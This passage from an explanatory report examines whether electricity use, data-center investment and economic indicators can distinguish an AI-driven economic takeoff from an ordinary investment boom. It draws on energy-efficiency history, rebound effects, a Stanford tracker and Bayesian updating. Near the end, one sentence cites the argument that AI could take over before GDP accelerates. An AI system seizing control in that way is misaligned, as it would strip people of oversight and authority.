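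| Price of renting chips | Rises, because each chip can do more valuable work | Also rises, because researchers compete for chips |

Chip prices could reveal an acceleration that does not show up in power data, though they do not distinguish between the two views. Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that computing prices may be rising, as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. An ordinary chip shortage would also raise prices.

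Epoch AI forecasts slower growth in the largest site's power by 2028, which would provide a better test. If growth in the total power of AI data centers also slowed but progress in AI capability did not, that would be strong evidence that software can sustain progress by itself. If both slowed, the result would be harder to interpret, since companies might have cut back on construction because progress had already slowed.

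### Earlier predictions that computing would swallow the grid

In 1999, the analyst Mark Mills estimated that the internet used about 8% of US electricity. He and Peter Huber predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would use half of the grid's output within a decade.

Koomey, then at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, checked the estimate with colleagues and found it about eight times too high. Mills and Huber had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, but a typical computer and monitor drew less than a fifth of that. The laboratory later estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity.

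Mills and Huber mainly made a measurement error, overstating consumption in 1999 itself. Their error did not show that computing could never use much power, and Koomey later estimated that the electricity use of the world's data centers doubled between 2000 and 2005.

*Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues, 2020) found that electricity use by data centers worldwide grew only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh. Over the same period, the number of computing tasks they could run at once grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level, so energy use per task fell by about 20% a year.

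Efficiency improved because servers used less power, especially when idle. Companies also moved work from small, badly cooled server rooms to large data centers, and used software to run several customers' programs on one machine. A company that replaced ten servers at 10% utilization with two at 50% could do the same work with far less electricity.

Part of this gain was available only once. The savings from closing a server room can't be repeated, and PUE is now near its minimum in the newest sites. Masanet and colleagues expected the remaining savings to offset the electricity demand from only about one more doubling of computing.

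But the bigger change since 2018 has been faster growth in computing. From 2010 to 2018, computing grew about 26% a year and computing per unit of energy grew about 25%, so electricity use hardly changed. AI computing per watt now grows 30–40% a year, but the largest site's computing capacity grows about 230% a year. Hardware efficiency is improving at least as fast as before, but it no longer comes close to offsetting the growth in computing.

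Data centers worldwide used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024, roughly twice the 2018 figure. Kim and colleagues cite average growth of 12% a year over the previous five years. That growth is much slower than that of the largest AI sites because most data centers still do ordinary work such as running websites and storing files.

The flat years also show that a major change in computing can barely register in electricity statistics. Cloud computing, smartphones and streaming video spread around the world between 2010 and 2018, while data centers' electricity use rose less than 1% a year.

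### The rebound effect

Efficiency gains can also increase electricity use, because people use more of a service when it becomes cheaper. This rebound can cancel some or all of the expected saving. The economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument in 1865 about steam engines, whose improved efficiency had led Britain to burn more coal.

The outcome depends on the price elasticity of use, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. When the price falls by a large factor, use grows by that factor raised to the power of the elasticity. The table covers a hypothetical case in which the price of an AI service and the energy it needs both fall by a factor of 100.

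| Price elasticity | Use of the service | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times as much | Falls by 97% |
| 0.7 | 25 times as much | Falls by 75% |
| 1.2 | 250 times as much | Rises to 2.5 times its old level |

Electricity use rises only when the elasticity is above 1. The price of AI also depends far more on chips than on power. Using Epoch AI's construction costs, and assuming that servers last five years and buildings twenty, electricity at $50 per megawatt-hour would be about 7% of a data center's yearly cost. Halving the electricity needed for each calculation would lower the total cost by only about 3%. A large rebound therefore also requires chips to become cheaper per calculation, as they usually have.

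Where power is scarce, rebound does not depend on price in this way. A company with a 500 MW grid connection and unmet demand for computing will use more efficient chips to do more computing with the same 500 MW, so it saves no electricity and the rebound is 100%.

Kim and colleagues added AI computing to GCAM, a model of the economy and energy system, to test how price and income affect electricity use. Their baseline, which assumes no improvement in energy efficiency, has US AI data centers using about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Raising the price elasticity from 0.2 to 1.2 changed electricity demand by no more than 5%. Raising the income elasticity, the percentage by which use grows when income grows 1%, from 2.5 to 3.5 increased mid-century demand by about 150%.

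Rebound could still be strong despite this result. Kim and colleagues held energy efficiency constant in these tests, so the price of AI computing probably changed too little for its elasticity to have much effect. If the price fell a hundredfold, as in the table above, electricity use would vary by a factor of 100 across the same range of elasticities.

The effect of income is also partly an assumption. The study's appendix bases income elasticities of 1.6 to 2.0 on comparable industries and treats values up to 2.5 as aggressive, but the 150% increase comes from a value of 3.5. Even with that value, income growth of 2% a year would increase AI computing by only about 7% a year, which cannot explain the present boom.

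In the study's "rapid" scenario, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.34 each year until 2035, close to the rate engineers have achieved. Kim and colleagues found that this drove electricity demand down to implausibly low levels. In reality, power at the largest sites has more than doubled each year, because companies have found new uses for AI and invested ahead of demand. The model's assumptions about income and price leave out most of this growth.

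In a takeoff, income could matter much more. With output growing 30% a year and an income elasticity of 2.5, AI computing would grow 93% a year. If hardware efficiency improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, AI's electricity use would still rise 38% a year. But the largest sites are already growing faster than that, even though the economy is growing at an ordinary rate.

Direct evidence of rebound in AI is scarce. Efficiency and total power have risen together, as the rebound argument predicts, but power might have grown faster if chips had not improved. From 2010 to 2018, efficiency held down total electricity consumption. To measure rebound properly, economists would need to compare similar customers who faced different prices for the same AI service.

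### Energy per query

Public discussion often focuses on the energy an AI model uses to answer one question. Epoch AI puts this below what a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, which is roughly 3 watt-hours. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth et al., 2025) puts the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, down 33-fold in a year.

Total electricity use is energy per query multiplied by the number of queries, so when energy per query falls, total use can rise or fall depending on how the number of queries changes. Google's data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, although its AI models were becoming more efficient.

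The amount of work in a query also varies. If a billion people each asked ten questions a day at 0.3 watt-hours each, the total would be about 1.1 TWh a year, or 0.2% of what the world's data centers use. But a request to an AI agent that writes software might lead to a thousand calls to the model. At the same 0.3 watt-hours per call, the request would use 300 watt-hours, and the agent may be doing work that would have taken a programmer a day. The figure for a median prompt doesn't reflect heavy use of this kind, and it excludes the electricity used for training and experiments.

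## Telling a takeoff from an investment boom

Data centers' electricity use can grow rapidly in a takeoff or in an ordinary investment boom. To tell the two apart, economists also look at output, productivity, and capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners of machines, buildings and software rather than workers.

### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching takeoff in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as growth that keeps accelerating, and dates its start to when growth passes 20% a year.

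In his model, the outcome depends on how easily businesses can replace workers with computers as computers get cheaper, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, computers take over a growing share of production, including the production of more computers, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the shortage of workers holds growth back however good the computers become.

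In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes about 70 years to explode, even with an elasticity of 1.25 and computers that improve 10% a year. Growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. In a 2017 draft of the paper, he found this share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year in the United States. At that pace, it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years.

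### How the Stanford tracker works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. Its researchers kept only three of Nordhaus's tests.

| Nordhaus's test | His result in 2017 | Stanford's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped, because estimates are unreliable |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | Kept |
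| Rising capital share of income | Positive | Kept |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because a takeoff could push the ratio either way |
| Rising share of computers and software in capital | Positive | Kept, as three indicators |
| Productivity growth that official figures miss | Negative | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

The lab added output growth, real interest rates, energy consumption and electricity generation. Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, should rise before a takeoff because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Two other indicators measure how much of each dollar spent ends up with capital across the whole supply chain. This share would be 100% if machines could build more machines without human help.

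Nordhaus did not use energy to test for a takeoff. He argued that efficiency gains could keep energy from limiting growth, since the energy needed for one calculation had fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the ENIAC computer of the 1940s. But computers' total electricity use rose over that period, an example of the rebound effect.

For each indicator, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a straight-line trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, before the pandemic and the AI boom. It allows for autocorrelated errors, meaning that one year above the trend tends to be followed by another. Without this step, a run of above-trend years would look more unusual than it is.

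The researchers use the fitted model to generate many artificial histories, then fit a new trend to each one to allow for uncertainty about the trend. They use each fit to simulate values for the years after 2019. They then compare the latest one-year average of the real data with these simulated values, using the 80th and 95th percentiles as cutoffs for mild and strong evidence. A result at or below the 20th percentile counts as evidence against.

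### Why the 2010 level matters

The lab centers the simulated values on the old trend's 2010 level and keeps that level flat instead of continuing the trend. An indicator that was already rising can therefore get a high rating just by continuing to rise.

Suppose an indicator rises 0.3 points a year and typically varies by 1.5 points around its trend (one standard deviation). By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level. The 95th percentile would be only about 2.5 points above the 2010 level, so the indicator would count as strong evidence even though its trend had not changed. An indicator that had been falling 0.3 points a year would have to climb about 6 points above its old trend to count even as mild evidence.

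The lab chose this design because it regards a persistent trend as evidence in itself. That is reasonable if a takeoff comes from decades of gradual automation, as in Nordhaus's simulation. The design is less useful for testing whether AI has changed anything since 2022, because a trend that began long before then could have many other causes.

The test is harder for electricity generation. Growth in US electricity use slowed between the late 1990s and 2019, so a return to the 2010 trend level would be rated only neutral. Electricity's mild rating is therefore better evidence of a real change than a strong rating for an indicator that was already rising.

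### The ratings and what chance would produce

On July 1, 2026, the lab rated six of its twelve indicators as mild or strong evidence, up from five in June. The additional indicator was real interest rates.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Electricity generation; real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research |
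| Neutral | Output growth; labor productivity; total factor productivity; primary energy use; capital's share of spending through the supply chain (two indicators) |

Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labor and capital cannot explain. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note revised in August, found no decisive evidence of a transformation. Its summary page, which includes data from July, reaches the same conclusion.

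If nothing had changed and the cutoffs were accurate, about 2.4 of the twelve indicators (12 × 0.2) would still reach "mild" or above by chance. Six looks much higher than that, and if the indicators were independent and had no trends, six or more would reach that level only about 2% of the time.

But in its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends. If those two would have passed anyway, the expected total is 4 (2 + 10 × 0.2), and the chance of six or more rises to about 12%. The indicators also overlap. For example, software appears in two of them, and labor productivity tends to rise and fall with output. In an extreme case, where the twelve formed four independent groups of three and the indicators in each group always passed or failed together, six or more would pass 18% of the time even without the upward trends.

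These calculations only test whether the economy has departed from its past. An investment boom would also be a departure and, like a takeoff, would raise electricity generation and the share of computers in business equipment. A high rating can therefore rule out stagnation without favoring a takeoff over a boom.

Electricity generation and primary energy use, which includes fuel, are more informative together than separately. An early industrial takeoff would probably raise both, but only electricity generation has picked up.

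### How a building boom raises growth

Panday and Gruenwald, writing for S&P Global, point out that investment in data centers directly raises output only during construction. Afterward, data centers that don't operate at a profit become stranded assets.

According to Epoch AI, US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking equipment doubled from 0.7% of GDP to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates AI's part of computer purchases by extending the 2015–2022 trend in those purchases and counting everything above it as AI spending. This method could include some ordinary office computers, and it could miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other computers.

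The effect of this investment on GDP growth depends on how fast it is growing:

contribution to growth = share of GDP × growth of investment × share made at home

If investment equal to 1.4% of GDP grows 50% in a year and half the money goes to imports, it adds about 0.35 percentage points to growth. If it then stays at that level for a year, it adds nothing to growth, and if it instead falls by half, it subtracts about 0.5 points.

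The investment boom raises GDP by less than it raises spending, because some of the spending goes to imports. Panday and Gruenwald estimate that data centers and related technology accounted for 80% of the growth in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025. But they estimate that US GDP that spring was only about 0.5 percentage points higher than it would have been if such spending had stayed on its earlier trend.

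Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) reviewed public data for the Federal Reserve in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* and found the data consistent with "a buildout phase". Productivity has grown faster in the industries that AI could affect most than in others, but the difference has stayed fairly constant over time. A widening difference would be a sign of broader change. They also caution that productivity gains from earlier technologies came years after the investment, so the absence of gains from AI now doesn't rule them out later.

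The boom is also narrow. An analyst at Pantheon found that US companies' investment in equipment would be shrinking without AI (Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). In an economy-wide takeoff, companies in many industries should be buying more machines, since each machine could produce more with less labor.

### Spending beyond cash flow

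Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle pay for much of the construction. Their capital spending has been growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, according to Epoch AI figures that The Decoder reports. If those trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. A year later, the companies would need savings or outside money to cover about 28% of their spending (1 − 1.23 ÷ 1.70), and a year after that, almost half.

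Those are simple extrapolations, but the companies are already raising money from investors. The five largest issued $136 billion of debt in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion to $730 billion over the first seven months of the year.

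Companies that rely on outside money would stop building if lenders lost confidence, and growth in electricity use would slow even if AI kept improving. This may not happen soon, since Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on AI computing.

### The fiber boom of the 1990s

American telecommunications companies made a similar bet on the internet. Their capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or about 21% a year. When the industry crashed in 2002, customers were using only 2.7% of the fiber-optic lines.

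The companies were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but they built too much too soon. The US economy grew more than 4% a year from 1997 through 2000, then went into recession in 2001. So a correct prediction about a technology, a surge of investment and several years of fast growth can all occur without a takeoff.

The comparison with fiber is limited because AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, so a company that buys them too early may never recover the money. Fiber lasts for decades, so later companies could buy the unused lines cheaply and fill them with traffic.

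Unused fiber draws no power, while a data center's power use gives some indication of how busy it is. If AI companies overbuild, their sites' load factors should fall. Even so, high load factors wouldn't rule out overbuilding, because a company with spare chips can keep them busy with free services or experiments that earn nothing.

### Output and productivity in 2026

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US output growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 3.4%. The agency's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, to 4.3%.

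An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year. Output rose about 1.1% during the quarter, but explosive growth of 30% a year would require 6.8% every quarter. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

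Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). In manufacturing it rose only 0.3%, which does not suggest that robots are transforming factories.

Productivity growth slowed during a year of record AI investment. It fell from 2.8% in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) to 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). The upward revision to GDP may add 0.2 or 0.3 points to the later figure, which would still leave it below 2.8%.

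Kokotajlo, like Yudkowsky, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that AI could take over before GDP accelerates, so normal GDP growth is only limited reassurance about AI.

### What four scenarios predict

The table compares four possibilities. In a software-led acceleration, better software makes AI improve faster on existing chips. In a compute-led acceleration, AI improves faster because companies add chips and power. In an economy-wide takeoff, output grows explosively. In a boom without payoff, companies build for demand that never arrives.

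| Signal | Software-led acceleration | Compute-led acceleration | Economy-wide takeoff | Boom without payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection requests | Stay on trend | Rise quickly, mostly from data centers | Rise quickly, from factories as well | Rise quickly, then developers withdraw many |
| Power contracts | Stay on trend | Rise, and buyers pay extra for early delivery | Rise across many industries | Rise, then buyers cancel or resell power |
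| Site capacity | Stays on trend | Grows faster than before | Data centers, factories and power plants all expand | Grows until funding runs out |
| Metered demand | Changes little | Rises with data center capacity | Grows more than 20% a year if supply allows | Rises, then levels off below capacity |
| Energy intensity | Changes little, or falls as AI services add to output | Rises slightly until output catches up | May rise as industry expands | Rises slightly, then resumes its decline |

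Requests, contracts and construction look almost the same in a compute-led acceleration and in the early years of a boom that never pays off, because companies make these commitments before they know how much customers will pay for AI. Metered demand distinguishes the two only later, when the new sites either fill up or sit partly idle.

An economy-wide takeoff should be easier to recognize. Current US data don't look like one. The EIA forecasts that power generation will grow 2.7% in 2026, and the demand for new grid connections comes mainly from data centers. The power of the largest AI site also hasn't grown faster than its trend since 2024. The evidence fits a rapid expansion of computing whose economic payoff is still uncertain.

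A software-led acceleration could be happening at the same time and barely affect any of these signals. The scenarios can also follow one another. Investors could lose their money in a crash, and AI could still transform the economy ten years later, using better chips in the same data centers.

### Updating on one reading

Bayes' rule also applies to the tracker's electricity rating. Suppose an observer again gives a takeoff a 10% chance, and thinks electricity generation would earn at least a mild rating with probability 0.6 in a takeoff and 0.4 otherwise, because hot summers, electric cars and ordinary booms also raise it. All three numbers are invented. After seeing the rating, the observer should believe in a takeoff with this probability:

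(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 ÷ 0.42 = 14%

The reading is only 1.5 times as likely in a takeoff as otherwise, so it moves the estimate by four percentage points. The starting estimate, or prior, matters much more. The same reading would raise an estimate from 1% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 39%.

Economists disagree about the right prior for explosive growth. Some cite the Industrial Revolution, when growth in British output per person rose about 15-fold, from 0.07% to 1.02% a year. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, considers this precedent misleading. Before the Industrial Revolution, output varied so much from year to year that annual growth of ten times the average was fairly common, but it is much rarer today. Clancy estimates that an acceleration of the same size relative to these yearly swings would now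 raise growth in the richest economies to only about 2.8% a year.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively but consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Many people in the AI industry expect much faster growth, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15% a year. People with these different expectations can see the same electricity data and still disagree.

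Normal readings are evidence too. Suppose output growth would look normal in half of early takeoffs and in 90% of other cases. Seeing normal growth after the electricity reading would then lower the estimated probability of a takeoff from 14% to about 8%, slightly below the observer's estimate before either reading.

### Signals with a common cause

It is tempting to add up the signals. If an observer saw five readings, each 1.5 times as likely in a takeoff, and treated them as independent, the estimate would rise from 10% to 46%:

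odds = (1 ÷ 9) × 1.5⁵ = 0.84, or a probability of 46%

Most of the electricity signals come from the same spending. When a large technology company decides to build a data center, its developer requests a grid connection and its power supplier may order turbines. The utility raises its demand forecast, which can push up capacity prices, and the construction then appears in satellite images. Because all five signals follow from one decision, they are all misleading if that decision was a mistake.

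The correct calculation uses the probability of each new signal given the ones already seen. Suppose an observer has counted a surge in connection requests, which raised the estimated probability of a takeoff to 14%. Turbine orders then rise. If developers who request connections usually need turbines, orders might follow with probability 0.95 in a takeoff and 0.90 in a boom. The second signal would raise the estimate only to 15%.

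Of the six tracker indicators that the lab rates as mild or strong, four could partly reflect the same investment boom: electricity generation, software, the share of information equipment in business assets, and real interest rates. Data center spending increases the equipment share, and heavy borrowing to pay for it may help to raise real interest rates.

More independent evidence would have to come from outside the companies that build data centers. Examples are productivity at companies that use AI and electricity use by factories that have nothing to do with AI. AI companies' revenue is less independent than it appears, because some of their largest customers are other AI companies, which pay with money from the same investors.
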